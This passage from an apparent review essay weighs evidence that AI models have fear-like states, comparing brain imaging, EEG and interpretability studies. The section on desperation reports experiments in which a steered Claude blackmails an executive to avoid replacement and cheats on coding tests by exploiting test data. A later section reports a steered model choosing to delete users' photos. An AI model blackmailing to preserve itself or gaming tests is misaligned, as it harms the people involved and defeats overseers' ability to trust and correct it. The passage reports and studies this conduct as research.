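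The researchers could also predict the fear profiles from the activations of two networks that processed the pictures: VGG19, which was trained to name objects, and CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions. The VGG19 result is easier to interpret, because CLIP's captions came from the internet and some may have described animals as scary. The researchers also used CLIP to generate pictures meant to score high on particular people's fear. These pictures had features of bees, worms, caterpillars and spiders, but they didn't look frightening to the researchers, who did not test them on anyone else.

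### Where the fearful brains differed

The groups did differ in how visual areas related to other parts of the brain. The researchers trained decoders on nine other regions and checked whether the decoders' predictions rose and fell together with those from the visual areas. Fearful people showed stronger coupling between visual areas and several parts of the prefrontal cortex, and between the fusiform gyrus and the insula. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in coupling with the amygdala.

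This fits LeDoux's view that subjective fear depends on the cortex. An earlier study by the same group also supports it. Amygdala activity predicted how much people sweated when they saw threatening animals, but activity in prefrontal areas better predicted how afraid they said they were.

The negative result for the amygdala is weak evidence, though. The voxels measured 3 by 3 by 3.5 millimetres, so only a few dozen fit into each amygdala. Each person also saw 90 pictures of every kind of animal, and Wen and colleagues found that the amygdala's response to a threat fades within a few presentations. An amygdala that responded to the first few spiders and then stopped would have contributed little to the decoders. The positive results are only correlations, and some rest on as few as 22 of the 30 fearful people, because the decoders for the others did not produce usable predictions.

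The visual cortex result weakens two kinds of evidence that researchers often give for fear-like activity in AI. They show that they can decode threat from a network's activations, or that these activations match brain activity in people looking at threatening things. Both are true of the visual cortex of people who aren't afraid, so both can be true of a system that isn't afraid. A match with the brain of someone terrified of spiders is weak evidence of fear if the match would be just as close with the brain of someone who keeps spiders as pets.

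The same design would work for a language model. Researchers could scan people with and without a fear of flying while they read about a plane in heavy turbulence. If the model's "afraid" direction predicted brain activity equally well in both groups, it would reflect the story's content. A better match in the fearful group would be more interesting, although it could also occur because fearful readers pay closer attention.

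### Are the visual features part of the emotion?

In the 2019 paper *Emotion schemas are embedded in the human visual system*, Kragel and colleagues proposed that the visual system itself represents emotional categories, which would mean that the information in the visual cortex is not neutral. A schema here is a recurring pattern that goes with a type of emotional situation, as a dark alley or bared teeth go with fear. On this view, recognising such a pattern is an early part of the emotion. EmoNet can learn emotion categories from pictures, which shows that the patterns exist.

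Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues think the visual cortex represents only shapes and textures that happen to be common among feared animals. Their evidence counts strongly against the idea that the visual cortex produces the feeling of fear. It counts less against schemas, because an unafraid person can still recognise a cockroach as the kind of thing that frightens people. Defenders of Kragel's view could say that both groups have the schema but only the fearful group's brains respond to it with fear.

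VGG19's success is harder to fit with schemas if schemas are meant to be specifically emotional, because a network that learned only the names of objects contained enough information to predict people's fears. The two sides may partly be disagreeing about whether to call visual features that predict emotion "emotional". The answer matters little for a claim about AI, because people who are not afraid also have fear schemas, so finding one in a network would not by itself show that the network is afraid.

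### What a language model's answers predict

Language models can often label emotions as well as people can, so some researchers have used the labels to predict brain activity. Du, Lu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Bridging the behavior-neural gap*, using 2,180 emotional videos of about five seconds each. They gave a model three videos at a time and had it choose the one whose emotional effect differed most from that of the other two. Qwen2-VL, which accepts video, made about 7.1 million such choices. Llama 3.1, which accepts only text, made 5.5 million based on written descriptions of the videos.

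Du and colleagues used each model's choices to calculate 30 numbers per video, so that videos the model tended to group together got similar numbers. They then used RSA to compare the pattern of similarities between videos with fMRI data from five people who had watched them. Qwen2-VL's pattern matched brain activity better than Llama's pattern or one based on people's own ratings of the videos. In some voxels, its score was as high as 160% of the score of the ratings-based pattern.

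Du and colleagues take this to mean that the model captured the brain's organisation of emotion more faithfully than people's self-reports did. There are several simpler explanations. The researchers simulated the human choices in the odd-one-out task instead of asking people to do it. They based the simulation on ratings that people had given on fixed scales, with only 9 to 17 raters per video.

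The model's choices may also reflect information unrelated to emotion. It was told to describe the content of each video first and then the emotional response. If it grouped two videos because both showed food, its arrangement would match activity in brain areas that respond to food. In line with this, Qwen2-VL's advantage was clear in high-level visual areas and an area that processes motion, as well as in areas involved in understanding other people. None of its 30 numbers closely followed people's fear ratings, and the highest correlation with fear that Du and colleagues list is 0.40.

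For the RSA, the researchers kept the videos for which a regression had best predicted the brain's response, but they don't state which representation the regression used. If it used Qwen2-VL's numbers, the selection would have favoured Qwen2-VL. The paper also gives the number of selected videos as 100 in one sentence and 1,000 in another.

Du and colleagues analysed regions including the amygdala, the hypothalamus and the brainstem. They name the hippocampus and the cerebellum, but none of those three, as deeper structures where Qwen2-VL had an advantage. The study therefore offers little support for a match with the defensive circuit.

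In *GPT-4 accurately predicts human emotions at phenomenological and neural levels*, Suominen (2026) asked GPT-4 and 519 people to rate videos and pictures on 48 emotions and related qualities. GPT-4's ratings were close to the human ones. Suominen then used them in place of human ratings to map emotional responses in the brains of 97 people, and reports high accuracy. This could save researchers a lot of money, because rating a long film takes many hours of people's time.

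Both studies used only the models' answers and did not examine their internal activity. Du and colleagues present this as an advantage, since researchers can apply the method to commercial models whose activations are secret. But the results therefore can't support a claim about activity inside a model. Even the patient SM, who has no working amygdala, could probably rate a horror film well enough to predict activity in other people's amygdalas.

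### A pleasantness direction and scalp recordings

In *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote one short story for each of nine emotion categories and had a language model paraphrase each story 50 times. They averaged each model's activations over the paraphrases of each story, then found the direction along which the nine averages differed most. In most of the 14 models they tested, this direction ran from unpleasant to pleasant.

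The brain data came from an existing electroencephalography (EEG) dataset, in which 123 people watched 28 emotional video clips while 32 electrodes on the scalp recorded voltages. The researchers averaged the recordings across people and over the length of each clip, which left 160 numbers per clip (32 electrodes times five frequency bands). They also ran a written description of each clip through the language model and measured its position along the pleasantness direction. They then used ridge regression to predict this position from the EEG, holding out one clip at a time.

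With the language model Qwen3-4B, the correlation between predicted and actual positions was 0.80. For a random direction it was 0.07, so the regression doesn't work for every direction. When the researchers replaced the model's direction with people's own pleasantness ratings, the correlation was 0.86, so the model's activations gave roughly the same result as a questionnaire. The paper's headline figure of 0.87 comes from the text part of CLIP, not from a large language model.

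Most of this result came from a few clips. The strongest signal was at one electrode near the back of the head, in one frequency band. There, the correlation was 0.87 for the nine clips meant to evoke anger, amusement or tenderness, and −0.02 for the other 19, which included the clips meant to evoke fear. The signal shared by the EEG and the language model therefore separates anger from warm feelings but provides no information about fear.

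The match was also weaker in individuals than in the average of all 123 people. Individuals' correlations averaged 0.021 at fixed electrodes. That figure rose to 0.616 only when the researchers picked each person's best electrode after seeing the results.

The researchers also found that, among 36 networks that could be used to recognise emotions from EEG, the more accurate ones followed the pleasantness direction more closely (correlation 0.885). They describe the networks as having rediscovered the direction without training on it. But 6.5% of random directions gave a correlation at least as high, so the result doesn't reach the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

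An EEG electrode on the scalp picks up the combined voltage of many neurons, mostly in the cortex, after the skull has blurred it. The amygdala and the PAG, which are part of the fight-or-flight circuit, lie deep in the brain, and their signals are so faint at the scalp that an ordinary 32-electrode recording can't separate them from the rest. Even a strong signal at the back of the head may not come from the visual cortex, because voltages spread through the head. Muscles in the scalp and neck also produce signals in the highest frequency band, where this match was strongest, and people may tense these muscles more during an upsetting clip.

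In their discussion, Radwan and colleagues attribute the match to the processing of visual content in highly arousing clips, and say they claim only that the direction exists in both kinds of data. They make a much stronger claim in the abstract, where they write that the same direction "lives inside language models and inside human electrophysiology".

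## Fear representations found inside language models

A match with brain recordings can't establish the fifth premise, that the matched activity does the same job in the network as in a person. That takes evidence about causes inside the network. For language models, the most detailed evidence of this kind comes from the study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Sofroniew and colleagues published in April 2026. Their results can show whether something in Claude tracks danger and changes what the model does, but not whether Claude resembles the amygdala or any other part of the brain, because the study used no brain data.

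### How Anthropic found the "afraid" direction

The researchers looked for a direction for each of 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, they took these steps:

1. They had Claude write short stories about a character who feels the emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms.
2. They ran the stories back through Claude and averaged the residual stream over each story, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear.
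3. They averaged the results over all 1,200 stories for the emotion and subtracted the average over all the emotions. This removes whatever the stories have in common.
4. They ran emotionally neutral dialogues through Claude, found the main patterns in its activations (enough to explain half of the variance), and removed these patterns from the direction.

The last step is meant to remove accidental content. Suppose an "afraid" direction is (0.6, 0, 0.8), and the first number mostly follows sentence length in neutral dialogues. Removing the pattern (1, 0, 0) leaves (0, 0, 0.8), which no longer responds to sentence length. The main findings also held without this step.

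### Danger without words for fear

The "afraid" direction makes Claude more likely to write tokens such as "panic" and "terror". Activation along this direction is also high when a user writes that their phone is almost dead and someone is breaking into their apartment, even though the message never mentions fear.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because stories about break-ins tend to use particular words. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how well vocabulary alone can identify a story's emotion. He used static word embeddings, which give each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. To represent a story, he averaged the lists for its words, ignoring their order. Anthropic had not released its stories, so he used 709 that another model had written for 12 emotions under the same instructions. On new topics, the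 averages identified the right emotion 41 to 51% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing. Directions based only on the emotion words, without any stories, were right 28 to 33% of the time. A system that only averages words can therefore often identify an emotion that a story doesn't name.

Another of Sofroniew and colleagues' tests is much harder to pass this way. They gave Claude the message "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" and changed only the number. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" reading rose and the "calm" reading fell. In a second version, a cheerful user says their pain is gone and asks for help getting more of the drug. Early layers responded similarly to 1,000 and 8,000 milligrams, but in later layers the "terrified" reading was clearly higher for the larger dose.

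The user in the second version feels great, so the reading can't be following the user's mood. It seems to reflect how dangerous the situation is. Barenholtz agrees that averaged word vectors can't be used to test such cases. The reading is evidence for one signature of the human circuit, a response that scales with threat, although a good concept of fear could produce it too.

### Steering Claude's preferences

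To find out whether the directions affect behaviour, the researchers first measured Claude's preferences among 64 activities. They asked it to choose between the two activities in each of the 4,032 ordered pairs and turned the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Scores tended to rise with an activity's "blissful" reading (correlation 0.71) and fall with its "hostile" reading (−0.74).

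They then added a direction while Claude was reading half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of these activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been chosen half the time against some alternative would now be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

They repeated this with 35 directions and found a correlation of 0.85. The directions whose readings best predicted Claude's preferences also tended to change them most. This does not mean that emotions explain 85% of the preferences. The experiment also provides little evidence about fear in particular, since pleasant directions generally made activities more attractive and unpleasant ones made them less so. Adding the "hostile" direction to an activity could simply make Claude interpret that activity as hostile.

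### Desperation, blackmail and cheating

Two tests gave Claude an opportunity for misconduct. In the first, Claude plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive responsible is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 for this test because the finished model too often identified the scenario as a test. In the second, Claude has to write a function that adds up a list of numbers faster than any honest solution could, but it can pass by exploiting a pattern in the test data.

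| Steering, at a strength of 0.05 | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

A strength of 0.05 means that the added vector is 5% as long as a typical residual stream activation. The blackmail rates in the paper are for a single scenario, although in a summary on Anthropic's website Sofroniew and colleagues describe the 22% as a rate across a suite of scenarios. The researchers tested cheating more broadly, on seven impossible coding tasks. The cheating rate across these tasks rose from about 5% to 70% as they raised the "desperate" strength from −0.1 to +0.1.

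The "desperate" reading also rises without steering. It rose as Alex reasoned that only seven minutes were left before new restrictions took effect. In the coding task, it rose after each failed attempt and fell once the cheating solution passed. The same direction responds to pressure and pushes the model towards drastic action, which is the best evidence so far that something in a language model functions partly like an emotion. It also responds to an eviction notice and a shrinking token budget, so it is much more general than a detector for one kind of danger.

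On the list task, steering towards "desperate" led Claude to cheat while its written reasoning stayed composed. This suggests that the cheating doesn't come only from Claude writing like a desperate person and then acting as such people do in stories. Steering away from "calm" also led it to cheat, but produced outbursts in capital letters. Steering towards "happy" and steering towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, so unpleasantness in general doesn't explain the blackmail.

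These results support a claim about desperation more than one about fear. The effect the researchers describe for "afraid" is harsher answers in a test of whether Claude flatters users. Steering away from "nervous" increased blackmail, apparently because Claude expressed fewer moral doubts, so nervousness seems to restrain the blackmail that desperation drives. Saying that Claude has "a fear response" would combine directions with opposite effects.

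The effects also depend on steering strength. Blackmail peaked at an "angry" strength of about 0.025 and then declined, because a very angry Alex told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), an audit of supposed parallels between language models and brains, reports that steering had seemed to work better in larger models partly because the strength was chosen arbitrarily. When the researchers chose the strength on separate data, steering still worked, but it no longer worked better in larger models.

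### Human-like dimensions

Claude's 171 emotion directions are arranged much as people arrange emotions. The dimension that explains the most variance among them (26%) runs from panic to joy, and the next (15%) separates calm states from intense ones. For the 45 emotions that people had also rated in an older study, the first dimension correlated with ratings of pleasantness at 0.81, and the second with ratings of arousal at 0.66.

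Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, and expect that simple word embeddings might show a similar structure. A model can learn from people's writing that terror is unpleasant and intense without having anything like a human emotional system. Pleasantness and arousal also don't distinguish fear from anger, because both are unpleasant and intense.

### The search for a lasting emotional state

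Persistence is another signature of the human circuit, but it is harder to find in Claude, because Claude's emotion readings mostly follow whatever is relevant to the next few words. When a user is upset and Claude is about to answer calmly, the readings change between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. Readings during the reply had a correlation of 0.87 with readings taken just before it, but only 0.59 with readings taken at the end of the user's message.

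The researchers also found that Claude has one set of directions for the emotions of whoever is speaking and a nearly unrelated set for those of the other person in the conversation. Both sets work in much the same way whether the speakers are the user and the Assistant, the character Claude plays, or "Person 1" and "Person 2". The researchers found no direction reserved for the Assistant. The human defensive circuit, by contrast, prepares a person's own body for danger.

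To look for a more lasting state, the researchers trained a classifier to identify which of 15 emotions a character felt. They wanted it to work even when the emotion was irrelevant to what the character was saying, so they generated five kinds of dialogue:

| What the character does | Accuracy on new dialogues |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71% |
| Hides it | 76% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 39% |
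| Writes a story | 76% |
| Discusses other people | 83% |

The researchers concluded that the classifier had probably learned quirks of the artificial dialogues. It was more accurate than guessing, which would be right about 7% of the time. But when they ran it on a large collection of ordinary documents, the readings were low overall, and the passages with the highest readings contained little emotion.

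Claude may not need a continuous signal because it can use attention to look up an emotion when it becomes relevant. For each token, an attention layer computes a key, which works like a label, and a value, which holds content. The better a later token's query matches an earlier token's key, the more of the earlier token's value the layer passes on. When the researchers gave Claude a text about two people with different emotions and then mentioned one of them again, that person's emotion reappeared in the later layers, but the other person's did not.

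In animals, continuing neural activity and hormones sustain fear, so it is likely to affect unrelated activities, as when someone who has just escaped a mugging jumps at a slammed door. A transformer's stored keys and values do not fade, but they affect a later word only if that word's query matches them.

Sofroniew and colleagues found something a little like spillover. They gave Claude two messages containing the same sentence about an anniversary party, one from a user whose marriage had been going well and one from a user whose marriage had been hard. In late layers, the "happy" reading stayed somewhat different between the two messages throughout that sentence. However, the state of a marriage is relevant to an anniversary party, so the evidence would be more convincing if a burglary mentioned early in a conversation changed how Claude handled a later question about tax.

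The researchers suggest that persistence may be the wrong thing to require of a transformer, since it can look up past events instead of keeping a group of neurons active. That is a reasonable defense of the claim that Claude does the same job as a frightened brain, but not of the stronger claim that it uses the same mechanism, because these are two different mechanisms.

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the emotion psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) accept that Claude interprets situations in an emotion-like way, but argue that an emotion must also reorganise how a system processes information. Fear narrows attention and speeds up decisions, and they think Claude's emotion directions do neither. They are right that a transformer runs each token through the same number of layers however urgent the situation is. Their claim about attention is weaker, because a transformer's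 attention depends on its activations and could shift towards threatening words. Researchers could test this by adding the "afraid" direction and measuring how much attention goes to each word.

Goldenberg and Gross also argue that a consistent fear vector looks more like a learned concept than an emotion, because brain activity during human fear varies between people and situations. But averaging 1,200 stories produces a single vector no matter how much the stories differ. Researchers can find a common pattern in brains too, as Zhou and colleagues did with their fear signature.

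### Circuits for emotional writing

A direction shows what a model represents, but not which parts of the model produce it. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for these parts in Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, and repeated the work in Qwen2.5-7B. They wrote 480 descriptions of everyday events without emotional words, and instructed the model to respond to each event once with each of six emotions: anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust. They then compared the six responses to the same event to separate the emotion from the event.

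They then ranked units by how strongly each pushed the residual stream towards an emotion's direction. They ranked attention heads, the parts of a layer that fetch information from earlier words, by how much the emotion's reading fell when they silenced each one. Silencing the top two to four units in every layer sharply reduced the reading, while silencing up to 128 had little further effect, and the heads showed a similar pattern. They then combined the most influential parts across layers into a circuit for each emotion and boosted it. The model expressed the intended emotion in 99.65% of new cases, compared with 91.22% for ordinary steering and 98.96% for simply telling it which emotion to express.

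This work is closer than the Claude study to the strongest version of the fight-or-flight claim, which is about parts and their connections. But the circuits lead from an instruction to sound afraid to text that sounds afraid. The researchers did not measure a response to a threat or a change in behavior, which are where an animal's defensive circuit begins and ends. In the ablation test, they measured only the reading along the direction, not whether the model could still write a frightened reply.

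A fear direction may not have a useful effect on a model's behaviour. In a small, informal replication with GPT-2, a direction separated frightening situations from calm ones in all 12 layers, with no overlap on new examples. Adding a little of this direction changed the model's answer to a question about a roommate's private messages into a story about romantic betrayal. Larger amounts made it repeat a sentence about being confused or one about being angry. GPT-2 often repeats itself this way when researchers disturb it, and the test used only one question, so the result is better evidence of the model's fragility than of an effect specific to fear.

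### A direction for pain

*The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, autumn 2026) is a study of pain that includes a comparison with fear and has better controls than most work on emotion directions. The researchers wrote 200 short sentences, each ending in "I feel:". Half described physical, psychological, social, moral or cognitive pain. The other half described fear, other negative emotions, bad news, harmless bodily sensations or neutral events. In 25 models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters, the researchers subtracted the average activations for the second half from those for the first.

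In every model, a randomly chosen pain sentence had a higher reading along the resulting direction than a randomly chosen control sentence between 91% and essentially 100% of the time. But static word embeddings reached 85 to 88% in Barenholtz's test, so much of this separation could come from vocabulary.

It is also unclear how distinct the pain direction is from the fear direction. Their similarity was only 0.12, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, partly because the researchers had subtracted the fear sentences when they constructed the pain direction. When they built both directions by comparison with neutral sentences, the similarity was 0.58. A researcher who claims that a model's "afraid" direction is specific to fear should therefore report the similarity under more than one construction.

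The reading along the pain direction was higher when users insulted or manipulated the model than when they described their own suffering. The fear reading showed the opposite pattern, averaging 0.38 standard deviations above the mean for users' suffering and 0.16 for hostility towards the model. Threats to shut the model down were an exception and raised the fear reading to 0.70. The researchers took these readings just before the model's reply, so the readings could reflect the fear of whichever character speaks next.

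### Choosing the harmful button

The researchers next asked whether a model would press a button to relieve its pain, as injured animals will choose food that contains a painkiller. They used three Qwen 2.5 models, which they had fine-tuned to stop answering that an AI has no feelings. While steering a model, they asked it to choose between two buttons with different descriptions. These are some of the results for the model with 32 billion parameters:

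| Choice | No steering | Random direction | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, not do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos, not turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete its own weights, not turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |
| End the conversation, not continue | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 4% |

*Researchers found a ‘pain’ signal inside AI models* (Lake, 2026), in the news magazine Fortune, reported that this model chose relief 55% of the time even though this deleted a user's family photos. The model chose to delete the photos even more often, 75% of the time, when the button offered no relief, so the 55% figure alone doesn't show that it was trying to escape its pain. When relief had no downside and the other button did nothing, steering the model towards pain made it choose relief less often, 56% of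 the time instead of 86%.

Tagliabue and colleagues also asked the model which button would be better to press and which would be worse. Without steering, the model always gave opposite answers. With steering, it named the harmful button for both questions on 52% of prompts. Steering seems to make the model more likely to name the harmful button regardless of the question, so its choices don't show a preference for causing harm. The effect also requires a particular steering strength. At half that strength, steering changed few choices, and at 1.5 times that strength, the answers depended on which button came first.

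Without steering, the model never chose the harmful button in 560 choices after conversations in which users insulted or manipulated it, although such conversations raise the pain reading. Removing the pain direction did not change the replies of 24 of the 25 models, but these models showed no distress to begin with, so there was little to change.

The fear results are the most relevant here, and they are negative. Steering the model with the fear direction led to harmful choices about as often as steering with a random direction, or less often. The model almost never chose to end the conversation, which was the option closest to flight. But the fear direction came from only 20 sentences, compared with Anthropic's 1,200 stories, and the researchers had chosen the steering strength to suit pain. A better fear direction at a different strength might have had an effect.

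*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) examines whether language models detect such steering, and concludes that they do not report injected pain states. It uses two controls that a study of fear could adopt. The first is a set of random directions scaled to change the model's next-word predictions as much as the pain direction does. Without this control, a model that detected only a disturbance would appear to have detected pain. In the second, the model judges the emotional tone of someone else's text under the same steering. If it also calls that text painful, the steering has affected its judgement of emotions in general, and its reports about itself are weak evidence that it detected the injected state.

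Some of the public argument has been about whether models feel pain, which these experiments don't address. After someone used the pain study's method to build an online "AI torture chamber", Salvaggio (2026) objected in *What the ‘AI Torture Chamber’ Debate Got Wrong About the Research* that people were treating the study as evidence that models do feel pain. He points out that Tagliabue and colleagues make no such claim.

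### Concepts learned from text

The main objection to all of this work is that the directions represent concepts the models learned from human writing. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) takes this view of the evidence so far, distinguishing emotion concepts from complete artificial emotions. The Claude study supports this view in one respect, because most of the structure was already there when the model had only learned to predict text. The emotion readings before and after Anthropic trained Claude to act as an assistant correlated at 0.83 for neutral prompts and 0.67 for challenging ones.

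Sofroniew and colleagues largely accept this but argue that the directions still matter. Claude does its work by playing the Assistant, so whatever it uses to represent a desperate character can also affect what the Assistant does. Blackmail by an AI system harms the victim just as much whether a concept or an emotion caused it.

This is good evidence that emotion directions matter for safety. It is weaker evidence that the model has something like the fight-or-flight circuit, because a concept can guide behaviour without that circuit. SM, the patient without a working amygdala, could presumably play a frightened person on stage. If Claude is doing something similar, adding the "desperate" direction changes its prediction of what the character it is playing will do next, and it then acts on that prediction.

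The two explanations make different predictions in situations where real fear differs from fear in stories. Frightened characters usually run or scream, while real animals often freeze when a threat is distant. If researchers added the "afraid" direction during a text game, a model that only imitated fictional characters would probably flee even from a distant threat. The test would need an unfamiliar kind of threat, because the training data also describes how real animals behave and the model could imitate those descriptions instead.

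## Comparing causes: damage and stimulation in brains and networks

Steering experiments show that directions such as "desperate" change what a language model does. The fifth premise also requires the matched activity to have the same effects in the network as in the human circuit. Recordings alone can't establish this, because two systems can produce identical activity and still work differently.

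Suppose two simple systems each have a detector and a motor unit, both of which produce 1 when a snake appears and 0 otherwise. In system A, the detector drives the motor unit, while in system B the eyes drive it directly and the detector affects nothing. Every similarity measure would give the two systems a perfect score. But if researchers hold the detector at 0 while a snake is present, system A stays put and system B still runs away. If they hold it at 1 when there is no snake, only system A runs.

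Removing information from recorded activations is not enough to compare causes. Oota and colleagues learned what the brain scores depended on by subtracting word length from models' activations, but this did not show what drove the models' behaviour.

### Matching one intervention to another

Causal abstraction maps the variables of one system onto those of another so that changing a variable in one has the effect predicted by changing its counterpart in the other. Usually one system is complicated and the other is a simple diagram of what the first is thought to compute. Researchers could map a brain and a network onto the same diagram, which would let them compare the two even if no part of the network looks like an amygdala.

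For fear, the diagram might contain two variables, the distance to a threat and the presence of a shelter. If the threat is far away, the right response is to keep watching. If it is close, the response is to flee to a shelter, or to fight if there is none. Researchers could test a language model against this diagram by swapping activations:

1. They run a story in which a bear is 500 metres away and a cabin is nearby. The model chooses to keep watching.
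2. They run the same story with the bear 5 metres away. The model chooses to run to the cabin.
3. They run the second story again, but replace the activations that supposedly represent distance with those from the first story.

If the mapping is right, the model should now keep watching and still be able to say that there is a cabin. As with similarity scores, researchers need to fix the mapping in advance and test it on new stories.

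Researchers cannot copy a pattern of activity from one moment to another in a person's amygdala. Damage disables a region imprecisely, and an electrode excites an unknown number of cells. Researchers can therefore use the human evidence to predict whether a response should get stronger or weaker, but not by how much.

### Double dissociation

An ablation can reduce fear simply by making a network worse at everything. To rule this out, neuroscientists look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs one behaviour and spares another, while damage to a different region does the reverse (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022, *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*).

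Suppose a blue light is always followed by a shock and a green light never is. Neurologists have reported the human pattern in the table below among patients with damage to one structure or the other. The network rows show what a matching double dissociation would look like.

| What is missing | Defensive response to the blue light | Naming the light that came before the shock |
|---|---|---|
| Amygdala | Lost | Kept |
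| Hippocampus | Kept | Lost |
| The network's "afraid" direction | Lost | Kept |
| The network's record of which light came first | Kept | Lost |

The last row would be the most informative. A model with only a good concept of fear presumably chooses its response using information about which light is dangerous, so removing that information should also remove the defensive response. A model that still avoided the blue light without being able to say which light was dangerous would have something more like a separate defensive system. Such a separation may be hard to find in a transformer, because avoiding the light and identifying it as dangerous probably both depend on information from the same earlier sentences.

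### A language network inside language models

Nobody seems to have published a paired experiment of this kind for fear. The closest precedent concerns language. Neuroscientists find the language network in a person's brain with a functional localizer, a short task that contrasts two conditions. They look for voxels that respond more to sentences than to lists of made-up words. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) applied the same contrast to language models.

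They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, all 12 items long, and recorded the output of every layer. They then selected the 1% of units whose activations were most reliably higher for sentences, which is about 1,310 units in a model with 32 layers of 4,096 units. They set these units to zero, tested the model, and compared the result with the effect of zeroing the same number of random units.

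Given the start of the sentence about the quick brown fox, one model repeated the word "fool" after its language units were removed, but finished the sentence correctly after random units were removed. On BLiMP, a test in which models choose the grammatical sentence from a pair, removing the language units cut Gemma-2B's accuracy from 81% to 52%, close to guessing. Across the ten models tested, removing language units had a large effect even when they made up only 0.125% of all units (0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units).

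The researchers also used localizers for two other human brain networks. The multiple-demand network is more active when a task is hard, so they contrasted hard and easy sums. The theory-of-mind network is active when people think about what others believe. Its localizer contrasts stories about someone with a false belief with stories about an outdated photograph or map. These are the average scores across ten models in each row, with 1% of the units removed:

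| Localizer | Test | Intact | Selected units removed | Random units removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Grammar and language understanding | 73.3 | 44.8 | 70.9 |
| Multiple demand | Mathematics | 37.5 | 34.3 | 35.7 |
| Theory of mind | Questions about beliefs | 64.9 | 60.0 | 60.1 |

For theory of mind, the selected units were on average no more important than random ones, though AlKhamissi and colleagues found some specialisation in individual models, three for reasoning and four for social inference. The random control was essential because one model's accuracy on false-belief questions fell from 51% to 18% whether it lost its theory-of-mind units or random ones.

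The study also shows that units with a larger causal role in a model do not necessarily get a higher brain score. When the researchers used very few units to predict activity in the human language network, the language units did better than random ones. With the full 1%, there was no significant difference in either of two fMRI datasets, even though the models relied far more on the language units.

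The parallel with people is also incomplete. People with damage confined to the language areas can often still do arithmetic, reason and understand other people's beliefs. AlKhamissi and colleagues could not show the same separation in the models, because a model that can't understand sentences fails every task given as text. A study of fear would have the same problem if its ablation damaged the model's ability to read.

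### Active units and necessary units

A larger study cast more doubt on the localizers for reasoning and theory of mind. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tested 11 language models and five models that also process images. They removed the localizer's top 1% of units or, as controls, random units or the 1% with the lowest activation. Removing the top units did not do significantly more damage than removing the control units on any of the six tests. On the mathematics test, removing the least active units did the most damage. On all three theory-of-mind tests, removing the units selected with sums did more damage than removing those selected with stories about beliefs.

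One explanation is that a localizer finds units that are more active during a task, whether or not they are needed for it. The stimuli may also have been too narrow, since 20 stories and some sums cover little of either ability. Both explanations are relevant to an "afraid" direction, which researchers also find by contrasting activations.

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) instead selected units by their estimated effect on the model's answer. They wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers. In one pair, someone either takes the credit for another person's work, which should cause anger, or helps with a flat tyre, which should cause gratitude. They then used a method called attribution patching. For each unit inside the layers, they multiplied the difference in its activation between the two versions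 by how sensitive the model's answer was to that unit. If a unit's activation changes from 1 to 3, and each extra point shifts the model's preference between the answers by 0.5, the unit's estimated contribution is 1.

The researchers used 46 tasks on language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, and six models with 24 billion to 123 billion parameters. They took the 0.1% of units that mattered most for one task, replaced their activations with those from the alternative version of the problem, and tested the model on the other tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points on tasks in the same domain and 2.5 points on tasks in other domains.

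| Units selected for | Drop on other tasks in the same domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | Less than 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Han and colleagues provide the best evidence so far of multiple double dissociations in language models. Unlike AlKhamissi and colleagues, they could disrupt a model's grammar while leaving most of its reasoning intact, perhaps because they removed far fewer units and chose them more precisely. Shared vocabulary within a domain doesn't seem to explain the result. GPT-2, which can't do the reasoning tasks, showed only a division between language and everything else.

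The headline average depends heavily on formal reasoning, which supplies 20 of the 46 tasks and about two thirds of the same-domain comparisons. The effect is much smaller for social reasoning, the domain closest to fear. Three of the nine social reasoning tasks involve inferring someone's emotions, but understanding that another person is afraid is different from responding to a threat.

Han and colleagues conclude that the models' organisation mirrors the brain's. They compared it with the divisions that neuroscientists have found in people, not with brain recordings or the effects of brain damage, and they note that many of their tasks have never been tested in a scanner. The result supports a similar division of labour, but it doesn't show that the corresponding parts work in the same way.

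### Training a model to mismatch the brain

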